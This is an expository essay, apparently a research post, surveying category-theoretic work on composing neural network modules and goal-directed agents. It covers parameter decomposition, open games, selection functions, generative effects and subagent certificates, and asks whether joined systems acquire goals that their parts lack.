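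The abstraction also seems useful in a few other cases. Cruttwell and colleagues apply their definitions to Boolean circuits, where ordinary slopes don't exist because the values are only 0 and 1. Mahadevan (2026), in *Rethinking AI*, argues that the whole field should move from approximating functions to extending functors, and lists backpropagation as one example among several. His more persuasive example is clustering, which means sorting data points into groups. Jon Kleinberg proved in 2002 that no clustering method satisfies all three of a set of natural-looking conditions. Gunnar Carlsson and Facundo Mémoli later got around this result by requiring a clustering method to be a functor. Kleinberg's theorem still stands, because they changed the requirements, but the categorical version led to a constructive algorithm.

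So the objection is too strong against categorical deep learning in general, but it has more force when applied to goals. An engineer who derives a layer from a symmetry learns which weights to tie together before training, but must still choose the loss.

### Modules nobody designed

In all of the work above, someone chooses the modules and then composes them. But training may organise a network differently. For instance, one layer may contain several unrelated mechanisms, or a single mechanism may be spread over several of the architecture's units. Researchers have looked for these learned modules in two main ways.

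The older way treats the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as the strengths of the links. Daniel Filan and colleagues, in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), trained small image classifiers, divided each network's neurons into clusters, and measured the n-cut, which is low when little weight crosses between clusters. They compared each network's n-cut with those of 320 copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. A network with no special structure would have a lower n-cut than all 320 copies only about 0.3% of the time.

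Results varied a lot with the dataset. Every network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, was more clusterable than all of its shuffles, as were two-thirds of those trained on MNIST. Of the 10 networks trained on the more varied photographs of CIFAR-10, only one was more clusterable than all of its shuffles, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic" in absolute terms. A follow-up, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), extended the tests to convolutional networks and to well-known image models that other researchers had trained. Trained networks were typically more clusterable than freshly initialised ones, and often more clusterable than their own shuffles.

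It's unclear how much we can learn about function from this. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022), which groups neurons by measures of similarity, warns that "modularity" in graph theory differs in important ways from modularity in engineering. Two clusters with few links between them might do the same job, and a single densely connected cluster might do several.

The newer approach, parameter decomposition, divides up the weights themselves according to what they do. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, which splits a trained network's parameters into components that add up to the original parameters, with only a few components active on any one input. The method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025)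 used smaller components and trained a separate function to predict which ones matter for each input, which better recovered the known mechanisms of toy models. Later that year, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended their method to transformers, the architecture behind language models.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a full, though small, language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices (leaving out those that convert words to and from numbers) into rank-one subcomponents. Each of these reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output. The training objective rewards four properties:

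- The subcomponents add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible matter for any given input.
- One can delete the rest, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each subcomponent is as simple as possible.

The third property is strict. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, both count as important, because deleting either one alone has an effect even though deleting both does not. The method therefore also searches for the combinations of deletions that do the most damage, and trains against them.

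The method had room for 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, only 205 of these, or 2.1%, mattered at each position in a text. Many have roles that people can recognise. For example, one pair detects the word "it" together with a form of "to be". The researchers could also use what they had learned to edit the model by hand, changing how it predicts emotions.

The quality of the reconstruction depends heavily on the test. With all subcomponents switched on, the decomposed model predicted text as well as the original did 82% of the way through its training. This figure fell to 27% when supposedly unimportant subcomponents were deleted at random, and to between 8% and 12%, depending on the cut-off, when only the important ones were kept. Deliberately harmful deletions were worse. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the gap between the two models' predictions by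 KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful deletions and 25 after 160 steps. They say the decomposition isn't robust to a search of that length, although they doubt that complete robustness would be desirable.

So this is good evidence that a trained language model has sparse, recognisable structure, and weaker evidence that these particular pieces are its true parts. The method also assumes some modularity. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise it couldn't be decomposed.

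The learned pieces don't follow the architecture's divisions. An attention layer, which moves information between positions in a text, consists of several parallel units called heads. The subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues found in these layers typically span several heads, although an engineer would naturally treat each head as a module.

None of the categorical definitions above predicts this. Learn can express it, because Fong and colleagues show how to copy and add signals in that category. One can copy a layer's input, send it through every subcomponent in parallel, and add up the results. But there are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum, and the functor applies equally well to all of them, so choosing one would require a further principle. Parameter decomposition chooses using sparsity, simplicity and deletion tests, which have more in common with causal abstraction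 than with the composition of lenses.

More recent categorical work has the same gap. In *Presenting Neural Networks via Coherent Functors*, Pugh, Grundy and colleagues (2026) represent an architecture as a formal theory whose models, in the logician's sense, are the networks with that architecture. The theory therefore admits every setting of the weights, including random ones, and can't single out the structure that training produces. Pugh and colleagues leave adding loss minimisation to future work.

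Even finding the right modules wouldn't settle whether they have goals. The pair that detects "it" has a role in the network, in that deleting the pair changes what the network does on certain inputs. But the feedback that shaped the pair came from the whole network's error, through whatever weights lay in between. A component has a goal of its own only if someone adds one to the model, as game theorists do when they attach a rule for choosing to the parameters of a lens.

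## Open games: combining agents that keep their own goals

Game theorists call such a rule for choosing a selection function. It takes a function k, which gives the outcome of each option, and returns the options that the agent finds acceptable. If X is the set of options and R the set of outcomes, a selection function has the form

ε: (X → R) → P(X)

where P(X) is the collection of all subsets of X. *Higher-Order Game Theory* (2015) builds a game from an outcome function, which describes the situation, and one selection function for each player. The selection function defines what that player considers rational, as *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* (2018) puts it.

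The standard example is argmax, which returns every option whose outcome is at least as good as all the others. If tea is worth 3, coffee 5 and cocoa 5, argmax returns coffee and cocoa. Escardo and Oliva describe the goal with a related function called a quantifier, which returns the outcome to aim for (here 5). A selection function then supplies an option that achieves that outcome.

Some goals don't involve maximising anything. For example, in a three-person vote between A and B, one voter may only want to have voted for the winner. Here k maps that voter's ballot to the winning candidate, and the goal is the fixpoint rule fix(k) = {x : x = k(x)}. If the other two both vote for A, fix(k) contains only A. If they split, the voter's own ballot decides the result, so fix(k) contains both A and B. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (2014) uses fixpoints in this way to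 represent coordination goals.

A contrarian who wants to have voted for the loser follows the opposite rule, {x : x ≠ k(x)}. When the others split, this rule returns no options. A maximiser with a finite list of options always finds at least one acceptable, so selection functions cover more than maximisers. They may cover too much, because a rule that accepts every option in every situation is also a selection function, and few people would call it a goal.

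### Leaving the surroundings open

Ordinary game theory starts with a whole game. In *Compositional Game Theory*, Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016) instead define pieces of games and rules for joining them. They call it somewhat surprising that this works, because the best move within a piece may not be the best move in the larger game.

An open game receives an observation from a set X and sends out a move in a set Y. A payoff from R then comes back, and the game in turn passes a value in S to whatever came before it. The game has four parts:

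- A set Σ of strategies. If the piece contains several players, each element of Σ specifies a strategy for every one of them.
- A play function, Σ × X → Y, which gives the move that a strategy makes after an observation.
- A coplay function, Σ × X × R → S, which gives the value passed back.
- A best response relation on Σ for each context.

For each fixed strategy, play and coplay form a lens. A context (x, k) summarizes everything outside the open game as an observation x and a function k: Y → R that gives the payoff for each possible move. In a given context, σ′ is a best response to σ if every player finds its own part of σ′ acceptable, assuming the others follow σ. A strategy that is a best response to itself is an equilibrium.

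The smallest open games, called decisions, use selection functions to define best responses. A decision contains one agent, whose strategy maps observations to moves. In context (x, k), the strategy is a best response exactly when the move it assigns to x belongs to ε(k), where ε is the agent's selection function. The other basic pieces are fixed functions and wires. Each has only one strategy, which is always in equilibrium because these pieces contain no players.

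### One game after another

Suppose that game G, with strategy σ, comes before game H, with strategy τ, and that the context of the pair is (x, k). H's context is straightforward. G makes some move y, so H observes y and faces the payoffs k. G's context takes more work, because G needs to know what each of its possible moves would bring. For each y, let H respond according to τ, look up the payoff in k, and let H's coplay function pass a value back. This gives a new payoff function for G:

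k′(y) = C_H(τ, y, k(P_H(τ, y)))

where P_H and C_H are H's play and coplay functions. A pair (σ′, τ′) is then a best response to (σ, τ) if σ′ is a best response to σ in the context (x, k′) and τ′ is a best response to τ in the context (y, k), where y is the move that G makes under σ.

For example, suppose a client pays a contractor a fee of 20 or 50 in advance, and the contractor then works carefully or hastily. Careful work is worth 70 to the client, and hasty work 30. Besides the fee, the contractor gets 3 from careful work or 1 from hasty work. The coplay function returns the value of the work minus the fee.

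| | Contractor works hastily for 20, carefully for 50 | Contractor works carefully for either fee |
|---|---|---|
| Client's payoff from paying 20 | 30 − 20 = 10 | 70 − 20 = 50 |
| Client's payoff from paying 50 | 70 − 50 = 20 | 70 − 50 = 20 |
| Client's best fee | 50 | 20 |

The client is the same maximiser in both columns. The contractor's plan affects the client only through k′. The signal that reaches a module in a neural network also depends on what comes after it, but the module has nothing else that could serve as its goal. The client has a selection function, which composition does not change.

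The left column also contains an odd equilibrium. The client pays 50 because the contractor threatens to do hasty work for 20, even though the contractor would prefer to work carefully at either fee. The definition allows this threat because it requires the contractor's plan to be optimal only at the fee the client pays. Game theorists rule out such threats with a stricter notion, subgame perfect equilibrium, and Ghani and colleagues note that their definition is weaker.

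### Two games at once

When two games run side by side, each game's context comes from holding the other game's strategy fixed. If k gives a pair of payoffs for every pair of moves, player 1's payoff function is the first coordinate of k with player 2's move held fixed, and player 2's is the second coordinate with player 1's move held fixed.

The prisoner's dilemma joins two decisions in this way. Each player cooperates (C) or defects (D), and the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's listed first.

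| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 2 from C and 3 from D. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 from C and 1 from D. Argmax returns D both times, and the same holds for player 2, so the only equilibrium is (D, D), with a total payoff of 2. A single agent maximising the total would choose (C, C), for a total of 4.

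Ghani and colleagues conclude that two maximisers together need not form a maximiser. One can invent a score that the pair maximises in the dilemma by making it highest at (D, D), but the score would have to change from game to game. In the dilemma, the players end up with (1, 1) although (2, 2) is available. In an easier game, where each player gets 2 for C and 1 for D whatever the other does, the same players choose (C, C) and get (2, 2), although (D, D) would give them (1, 1). No single ranking of payoff pairs produces both choices.

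The total isn't a neutral standard either. Suppose we multiply player 1's payoffs by 10. Neither player's choices change, but the total is now highest at (D, C), where it is 30, compared with 22 at (C, C). A goal for the pair therefore needs a way to weigh one player's payoffs against the other's, and the selection functions don't contain one. (Theories of bargaining and of pooling preferences try to supply it.)

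Some pairs of players have no equilibrium unless they randomise. For example, if one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ, their rules are *fix* and its opposite, and the game has the same best responses as matching pennies.

### Losing count of the players

Composition is supposed to be associative, but when three games run in sequence, their joint strategies take the form ((σ, τ), υ) or (σ, (τ, υ)), depending on which two we join first. These forms belong to different sets. Ghani and colleagues therefore count two open games as equal if their strategies match one to one in a way that preserves play, coplay and best responses. *Compositional Game Theory, Compositionally* (Atkey, Kupke and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar identification in a modular construction that covers many variants of open games.

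The identification may be too coarse, because it can equate games with different numbers of players. Once we fix the payoffs of the dilemma and close it off, it has four strategy pairs, and the best response is always (D, D). Now consider a one-player game with four options, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, where the best response is always option 4. If we match (D, D) with option 4, and the remaining strategies in any order, the two games are equal, as Ghani and colleagues point out. The same arrow therefore represents a game in which two agents frustrate each other and a game in which one agent gets exactly what it wants, so we can't recover the number of goal-holders from the arrow.

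They call this a technical consequence of their notion of equality, and say that a bicategory or double category avoids it. *Morphisms of open games* (Hedges, 2017) constructs the double category. Its horizontal arrows are open games, its vertical arrows are lenses, and the squares connecting them are morphisms, which are maps from one open game to another. A morphism between games with the same inputs and outputs is a function on strategies that preserves play, coplay and best responses, and therefore Nash equilibria. Regrouping three games is now an invertible morphism instead of an equation, so the dilemma no longer has to equal the four-option game.

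This repair is weaker than it may appear, because the matching between the two games satisfies Hedges's definition in both directions. The games are therefore still isomorphic, and the number of players cannot be determined from any property that isomorphic games share. The double category does keep the dilemma's strategy set in its original form, as pairs of C's and D's. A reader can guess from the pairs that the game has two players, but the definition does not include the number of players.

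In Hedges's construction, morphisms out of the trivial game can represent Nash equilibria and also subgame perfect equilibria, which rule out the contractor's empty threat. Morphisms also let us ask which changes to a game preserve its equilibria. *Category of strategic games and presheaf corresponding to solution concepts* (2026) studies a version of this question for closed games, treating each game as an object rather than an arrow. To carry Nash equilibria along consistently, a map between strategy profiles must at least be order-reflecting, meaning that if one profile's image ranks at least as high as another's, the first profile also ranks at least as high as the second.

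### Separating agents from their decisions

An open game combines the agent and the decision in a single piece. Capucci and colleagues separate them in their work on categorical cybernetics. They start from the parametrised optics that represent neural networks and replace the weights with strategies. The optic describes who can do what and which rewards come back along the parameter wire. A selection function attached to that wire determines which strategies are acceptable.

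Two selection functions ε and δ combine by the Nash product. The pair (x, y) is acceptable if ε accepts x when y is fixed, and δ accepts y when x is fixed. The Nash product of two argmaxes gives exactly the Nash equilibria of the two-player game. The result is again a selection function, now on pairs of options, so parts and whole have objects of the same type, as Kulveit required. But some selection functions on pairs don't arise in this way. One is "maximise the total", because a Nash product compares an outcome only with those that one player could reach alone. (This one-way passage from parts to whole makes the construction lax.)

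The separation lets Capucci and colleagues give both decisions in the dilemma to one agent. They keep the game and replace the two argmaxes with a single argmax over the sum of the payoffs. The only solution is then (C, C), which isn't a Nash equilibrium of the original game. This construction also fixes a technical problem that standard open games have with agents who make several decisions.

It is also narrower than open games. Every optic with a selection function determines an open game, but some open games don't arise this way. For example, suppose a piece has only one strategy, which always plays C, and we define it to be in equilibrium only when D would have given a lower reward. This is a valid open game, because best responses may depend on k in any way. But a selection function receives only the rewards of strategies the piece has, and this piece cannot play D. Little seems lost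 by excluding such cases, since it's hard to see what goal they would represent.

A companion paper, *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* by Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021), makes the number of players part of a game's definition. It labels the strategies and rewards by player and gives each player a selection function. One of its examples shows that two agents with the same goal aren't equivalent to one agent with that goal. The game has three players, two of whom always receive the same reward, and all three playing left is an equilibrium. If one agent makes the decisions for the two players with identical rewards, this is no longer an equilibrium, because that agent can improve its reward by changing both moves together.

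The same device works for networks in training. A generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which gives each image a score that should be low if the image looks real. Capucci and colleagues attach gradient descent to the generator's parameters and gradient ascent to the discriminator's. Both networks receive the same training signal, but the generator learns to lower the score of its images while the discriminator learns to raise it. The discriminator appears twice in their diagram, once for generated images and once for real ones, and copying one set of weights to both places makes the two appearances a single player.

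The conflict between the two networks therefore comes from a sign in the update rules that someone attached. Selection functions are only one of the things people can attach. CyberCat Institute's *Colimits of Selection Functions* (2024) describes open games as parametrised lenses "weighted" by selection functions, and Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto give a general definition that allows other weights.

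### Agents that only nearly optimise

Trained systems rarely optimise exactly, so it matters whether approximate goals also compose. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, calls a choice acceptable to within ε (now a number) if it would be exactly acceptable for some payoff function that differs from the true one by at most ε everywhere. T_ε G is the game G with this looser standard. For a maximiser with finitely many options, every option within ε of the best qualifies, and no option more than 2ε below the best does.

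Simultaneous play preserves this notion exactly:

T_ε(G ⊗ H) = T_ε G ⊗ T_ε H

The equation requires that one can always decide whether two actions are the same, a condition that is met if there are finitely many actions. Ghani found the equation surprising because an approximation to a large game needn't have the large game's structure.

In the dilemma, a player at (C, C) gets 2 and could get 3 by defecting. Raising the 2 by ½ and lowering the 3 by ½ makes them equal, so (C, C) becomes an approximate equilibrium at a tolerance of ½. (C, D) and (D, C) also qualify at that tolerance, but below it only (D, D) does. Raising the tolerance therefore doesn't move the players towards the highest total payoff. Approximate equilibria can also involve completely different actions, because the definition is based on how close the payoffs are. Ghani had first intended to study how close the actions are,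 but the mathematics worked less well.

Sequential play preserves less. Every approximate equilibrium of the joined game is an approximate equilibrium of the pieces, but Ghani doubts that one can prove the converse, and it is false in the client and contractor example. Suppose the contractor works carefully for either fee and the client pays 50. The client's payoff is then 20, but it would be 50 if the client paid 20. For the client alone, a tolerance of 15 can move both payoffs to 35, so paying 50 is acceptable. In the joined game, the tolerance applies to the value of the work. Changing the value of careful work moves both of the client's payoffs by the same amount, so the gap of 30 remains.

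The sequential result also requires "short" lenses, whose backward functions never enlarge differences in feedback. The lens that multiplies feedback by 3 isn't short, and neither is any network layer that amplifies its training signal.

Ghani also defines a distance between selection functions. If we replace each component of a simultaneous game with one within ε of it, the new game is within ε of the old one. In sequential games the distance can grow, but Ghani states without proof that this growth is bounded. So if training changes the agents' goals by altering each selection function only slightly, the equilibria of a simultaneous game remain approximate equilibria. Applying this result requires knowing the selection functions before and after training.

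### Does the whole have a goal?

Joining open games changes the players' contexts but not their selection functions, so the model assumes, rather than shows, that agents keep their goals when they are combined. If employees come to want whatever their company rewards, their selection functions have changed, and none of the operations described above represents this change.

Hedges (2019), in *The game semantics of game theory*, treats a whole open game as a single system that several players control jointly, while an environment chooses the context. The system's goal is to reach equilibrium, and the environment's goal is to prevent it. But every open game has this goal, and one with no players always achieves it, so we learn very little from it about any particular system.

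The Nash product is a better candidate for the pair's goal, because it is a selection function computed from the players' own selection functions and it differs between systems. Still, calling it a goal would stretch the word. In the dilemma it selects the outcome that both players like less than (C, C), because neither can do better by moving alone. It describes what results from the players' goals, and knowing it completely need not reveal anything that the pair aims at.

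To use any of this on a trained network, a researcher would also need to know its players and their selection functions in advance. In *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, Capucci and colleagues call selection functions "highly non-compositional" and suggest that modellers build the arena, meaning the game without its goals, before choosing the selection functions. That is reasonable advice for an economist, who can often assume that firms maximise profit, but a researcher studying a trained network is trying to find out what the selection functions are.

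## When the whole has a property its parts lack

A researcher who doesn't know the selection functions inside a network can still test whether a property emerges when two of its components are joined. The researcher determines the property for each component separately, combines the results, and compares them with the same property in the joined system. If the joined system has more of the property than the combined results account for, the property is emergent in a precise sense, and the equation that defines a functor has failed.

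### Comparing the parts with the whole

Let P(f) be the property of a component f, and let g∘f again mean "f, then g". The comparison is between P(g)∘P(f), the properties of the parts, combined, and P(g∘f), the property of the combined system. Puca, Hadzihasanovic and colleagues (2023), in *Obstructions to Compositionality*, distinguish three cases:

- P is lax if there is always an arrow from P(g)∘P(f) to P(g∘f). Whatever follows from the parts is then true of the whole, but more may be true of the whole.
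- P is oplax if the arrow runs the other way, so that one can get from facts about the whole to facts about the parts.
- P is strong if the arrow is invertible. The parts and the whole then determine each other.

The main example uses open graphs, which are networks of nodes and links with some nodes marked as inputs or outputs. P records which inputs have a path to which outputs. Graph G has one input and three outputs. Those outputs, nodes 1, 2 and 3, are also the inputs of graph H, which has one output. In G the input reaches only node 1, and in H only node 3 reaches the output. Combining these two facts gives no path from G's input to H's output.

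The joined graph does have a route, which enters H at node 1, comes back into G at node 2, and enters H again at node 3. P omits paths that start and finish on the same side of a component, such as G's path from 2 to 3, so combining P's results for G and H doesn't give this route, and P is lax but not strong.

### What a veil hides

Elie Adam developed a general theory of such cases in a doctoral thesis at MIT. Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *Generativity and Interactional Effects*, give the simplest version. Any two systems s and s′ join to form a system s ∨ s′. A veil φ maps each system to what an observer sees of it and hides the rest. The veil has generative effects if, for some pair of systems,

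φ(s ∨ s′) ≠ φ(s) ∨ φ(s′)

A veil must meet two conditions: adding to a system never removes anything from what the observer sees, and anything the observer might see has a single simplest system that accounts for it. Because of the first condition, the observer sees at least as much in the whole as in the parts together, so the comparison is one-way, as with a lax functor.

For example, suppose there are three nodes. One system links 1 to 2, another links 2 to 3, and the veil shows only whether 1 and 3 are connected. The result is "no" for each system, and combining the two results also gives "no". But the joined system contains the path 1–2–3, so its result is "yes".

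(Strictly, this map breaks the second condition, because a direct link from 1 to 3 and the path through 2 both account for a "yes" and neither contains the other. Adam and Dahleh fix this by treating any nodes that have a path between them as directly linked, which makes the direct link the simplest system and doesn't affect the result.)

*On the mathematical structure of cascade effects and emergent phenomena* (Adam and Dahleh, 2019) defines a relation that shows how much more than "yes" or "no" one needs to know about each part. Two systems are equivalent if the observer sees the same thing when any given third system is joined to either one. The eight possible sets of links among three nodes fall into four classes: no links, only 1–2, only 2–3, and the five sets that already connect 1 to 3. Anyone who knows the class of each part can work out what the observer will see for the whole. This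 is the substitution test for roles from the telic science posts, carried out in every context, which is easy with three nodes but infeasible for a large network.

A part can also contribute to the whole while showing nothing by itself. In another of their examples, one system consists of the rule "if A is infected, B becomes infected", and the other of the fact that A is infected. The veil shows which nodes end up infected. It shows none for the first system, so someone who tested that system alone might conclude that it was inert. It shows A for the second system, and both A and B for the two together.

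The simple theory assumes that there is only one way to join two systems, that order doesn't matter, and that joining a system to a copy of itself changes nothing. These assumptions suit collections of links or rules but work badly for agents, since the client and the contractor can't swap places, and two identical traders in a market are still two traders. In the general theory, Adam replaces the join with a colimit, which allows many ways of joining systems. Memory evolutive systems use the same construction to bind components into new levels.

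### Measuring the gap

Puca and colleagues list the obstructions that keep the comparison arrow from being invertible. If the arrow is an ordinary function between sets, the basic obstructions are of two kinds. An element of the whole's property may come from no combination of the parts' properties, or two different combinations may give the same result. The open graph example has exactly one obstruction, the missed route. Merging G's outputs 1 and 3 removes it, because G's input then visibly reaches the node that leads to H's output. Changes of this kind, which preserve the links in each part, can remove obstructions but can't turn something the parts already explained into an obstruction.

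Selection functions have obstructions of both kinds. "Maximise the total" is an obstruction of the first kind because it is not the Nash product of any two players' rules. An obstruction of the second kind occurs when one player's rule never accepts anything. The Nash product then accepts nothing either, whatever the other player wants, so many different pairs of goals produce the same result.

The method needs very little structure, but it requires already knowing the property of the whole. Puca and colleagues say their measure contains no information beyond what is in the functors and categories, and they describe their examples as proofs of concept.

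Adam and Dahleh translate the problem into linear algebra to try to compute the gap without inspecting the whole. Each node gets its own independent direction, e₁, e₂ and e₃, and the vector eᵢ − eⱼ represents a link between nodes i and j. Two nodes are connected exactly when the difference between their vectors is a sum of multiples of the links' vectors. Neither e₁ − e₂ nor e₂ − e₃ is a multiple of e₁ − e₃, but their sum is e₁ − e₃.

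One can predict this from the separate systems by counting the clusters that contain neither node 1 nor node 3, both in each system and in the part they have in common. Here the systems share no links, so node 2 is a cluster by itself in the common part and the count is 1. In the first system node 2 is linked to node 1, and in the second it is linked to node 3, so both counts are 0. By this calculation, anything that is separate from both ends in the common part but attached to an end in each system creates a new connection between the ends. If the second system had the same link as the first, that link would be in the common part, so the count there would be 0 and no new connection would appear. Adam and Dahleh wrote a program that gives the right answer in both cases.

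In general, the emergent effect is a loss of exactness. A sequence of maps is exact if the outputs of each map are precisely the elements that the next map sends to zero. When two linear systems join, exactness guarantees that everything in the whole comes from the parts. Applying a veil can destroy this guarantee by making the sequence inexact. The counts above are the dimensions of spaces that Adam and Dahleh add to the sequence to make it exact again.

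*A Categorical Framework for Quantifying Emergent Effects in Network Topology* (Li, Pardo Guerra and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a measure for networks. It starts with an analogy from calculus. Suppose that joining two numbers means averaging them, and that the property is the square. The average of 1 and 3 is 2, whose square is 4, but the average of their squares, 1 and 9, is 5, which leaves a gap of 1. A straight-line function would leave no gap, and in general the gap's size depends on the second derivative. For a functor Φ, a derived functor, written R¹Φ, plays the role of the second derivative. If A is the part that two systems share, and R¹Φ(A) is zero, then joining them along A produces no emergent effect. If it isn't zero, an emergent effect is possible, though a particular pair of systems may not have one.

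In their model, each node of a network is a vector space and each link is a linear map. Φ deletes some of the links. In numerical experiments on networks with different connectivity, their measure correlated with an existing measure of emergence from information theory. This is some evidence that the two measure something in common, but not that either would detect a goal.

The assumptions are also strong. The systems and their observed properties must both form abelian categories, where we can add arrows and take kernels, as with matrices. Φ must respect this addition and preserve exactness on one side, but trained networks have non-linear steps between their layers. Goals don't add like matrices either, since knowing which option maximises each of two payoff functions doesn't generally tell us which option maximises their sum. Li and colleagues also compute the measure for networks without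 directed loops, whereas any agent that reacts to the effects of its own actions is part of a loop.

### If the property is what a system pursues

Applying the test to goals would require a rule for joining systems, a functor that assigns each system its goals, and a way to combine two systems' goals for comparison with those of the joined system. A thermostat shows how much of this is possible. It joins a sensor, which sends a signal exactly when the room is cold, to a heater, which warms the room if it receives the signal and otherwise does nothing. The example covers only the conditions in which the room could settle.

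| Room | Signal | Fits the sensor's rule | Fits the heater's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | On | Yes | No |
| Cold | Off | No | Yes |
| Warm | On | No | Yes |
| Warm | Off | Yes | Yes |

The veil here reports the temperature and hides the signal. The room could settle at either temperature with the sensor alone or with the heater alone, so combining these two reports leaves both temperatures possible. But only the last row fits both rules, so the joined system can settle only at "warm". Adam and Dahleh show that reporting one variable and hiding the others is always a veil, so the thermostat has a generative effect in the full technical sense.

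Few people would say that a marble in a bowl pursues the bottom, even though it has only one place to settle. So having only one place to settle doesn't show that the thermostat has acquired a goal that neither part had. A more demanding property would be the list of temperatures that a system maintains when something disturbs them. The thermostat's list contains "warm", and its parts' lists are empty.

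If we add an open window on a day so cold that the heater can't keep up, the larger system maintains no temperature, although the thermostat inside it did. This violates the first condition on veils, that adding to a system never takes anything away. The voting committee has the same problem, since each member has a ranking and the committee has none. If a company gains some goals that its departments lacked and blocks some that they had, there is no comparison arrow in either direction, so the functor is neither lax nor oplax. I think this is the most serious obstacle to using the theory for goals, because conflict between agents is where one would want to use it.

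None of these papers applies the test to a system's goals. Li and colleagues come closest with a machine learning example, in which two small models combine into a larger one and the property is what each model can do. They offer this as an illustration and don't calculate anything from it. An ability also isn't the same as a goal, since a model that can write malware need not have the goal of writing it.

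### Certificates for subagents

A safety engineer might only need to show that some guarantee about each subagent still holds when the subagents work together, rather than know everything the composite agent pursues. In *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) propose conditions under which such guarantees hold, as part of a larger scheme for comparing agent architectures such as reinforcement learning and its causal variants. An architecture specifies which components may connect, what kinds of knowledge the agent stores, and which constraints any implementation must satisfy. An agent is a pair of functors that turn the components and the knowledge into concrete processes.

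A certificate for an agent consists of a theorem, a translation of the theorem's terms into features of the agent, and evidence that the agent satisfies the theorem's hypotheses. If a checker accepts the evidence, the theorem's conclusion holds for the agent. De los Riscos and colleagues say that two certificates combine into one for the composite under three conditions:

1. The terms of the two theorems, and their translations, fit together into one vocabulary for the composite.
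2. The hypotheses that the two certificates establish, along with any checkable assumptions about the interface, cover what the theorem about the composite requires.
3. A mechanical procedure can build evidence about the composite that the checker accepts.

Suppose two purchasing agents share an account that holds £100. Each has a certificate that it won't overdraw the account, based on the theorem that an agent with a £60 spending limit can't do so if nobody else withdraws money. Each certificate is valid separately, but when both agents spend, the assumption about other withdrawals is false and they can spend £120 in total. A theorem about the pair would need a further assumption about the interface, that the two limits add up to no more than £100. If each limit were £50, the procedure in the third condition would only have to add two numbers.

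The third condition comes close to assuming the result, because it requires acceptable evidence about the composite itself. It helps only if the procedure takes much less work than analysing the composite from scratch, as it does with the spending limits. Certificates also cover only the properties someone thought to state, so they can't reveal an unexpected goal.

The framework is unfinished. De los Riscos and colleagues mark the section that contains these conditions as "deprecated" and plan to reformulate it, although they stand by the ideas. They have not yet proved the general theorems in their appendix, including one stating that admissible agents can be combined whenever their architectures' constraints are compatible.

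Neural networks cause a further difficulty because the framework requires an agent's concrete learning step to match its description at the level of knowledge. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an experience changes the estimated value of one action in one state. A network that learns from the same experience changes its weights, which usually alters its estimates for other states and actions too. De los Riscos and colleagues acknowledge that the exact match generally fails for networks, and leave a weaker condition for future work.

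### Dependence on the veil

One objection to this approach is that an observer can make emergence appear or disappear by choosing what to look at, and Adam and Dahleh agree. A veil has no generative effects if it hides nothing or if it hides everything. If the thermostat's observer records the signal as well as the temperature, the observer can fully explain the whole from the reports on the two parts. Conversely, if neither of two systems contains the other, an observer can make their combination count as emergent by defining a veil that reports only whether a system contains both. Adam and Dahleh conclude that generative effects belong to the situation and not to the system.

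So the claim that a group of agents has an emergent goal is incomplete until someone says what counts as a goal and what the observer can see of each agent. This is less of a problem for a safety test, where the tester can fix the property in advance. Suppose the test is whether a system could log in to a bank account. One component can read a password file but can't reach the bank, and another can reach the bank but has no password. Together they can log in, just as the links 1–2 and 2–3 together connect 1 to 3. Properties like this fit the theory much better than goals do, as long as adding a component never takes access away.

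### Naming and predicting

The other objection is that the inequality only gives a name to emergence after someone has observed it, because one has to join the systems to find out whether φ(s ∨ s′) differs from φ(s) ∨ φ(s′). This objection holds for the definition, and largely for Puca and colleagues' obstructions, but not for the linear method. For networks that overlap in only some of their nodes, Adam and Dahleh can predict whether a path will form by comparing the dimensions of spaces built on the shared nodes alone. Someone testing one network with many partners therefore only has to analyse that network once.

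The prediction depends on having a good translation into linear algebra. Adam and Dahleh note that one problem may have several translations and that some capture its structure better than others. They also expect that in some cases nearly all the hidden mechanisms will matter, so predicting the effect will take almost as much information as describing them in full. The translation for paths needs one vector per link. These papers contain no comparable translation for an agent's goals, so the objection still holds there.

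## Memory evolutive systems: how new levels form

Adam's general theory joins systems by taking a colimit, a construction that binds a pattern of linked components into one object. Ehresmann and Vanbremeersch (1987), in *Hierarchical evolutive systems*, had already used colimits to model how biological and social systems form new levels of organisation. They later added a memory and a network of internal decision-makers, and called the result a memory evolutive system. The intended examples include cells, brains and companies. Unlike lenses and open games, which start with a fixed set of components, this model allows components, levels and decision-makers to appear and disappear, so it covers reorganisation as well as learning.

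### A category for each moment

Ehresmann and Vanbremeersch (1999), in *Memory Evolutive Systems*, assign a category K(t) to each time t. Its objects are the components that exist at t, and its arrows are the channels through which they interact. For any later time t′, a transition functor takes what exists at t to what it has become at t′. This functor is partial because it applies only to the components and channels that survive, which excludes, for example, cells that die and employees who leave. The transitions must also be consistent. If a component survives from Monday to Tuesday, it survives from Tuesday to Friday exactly when it survives from Monday to Friday, and the transition through Tuesday leads to the same object on Friday as the direct one.

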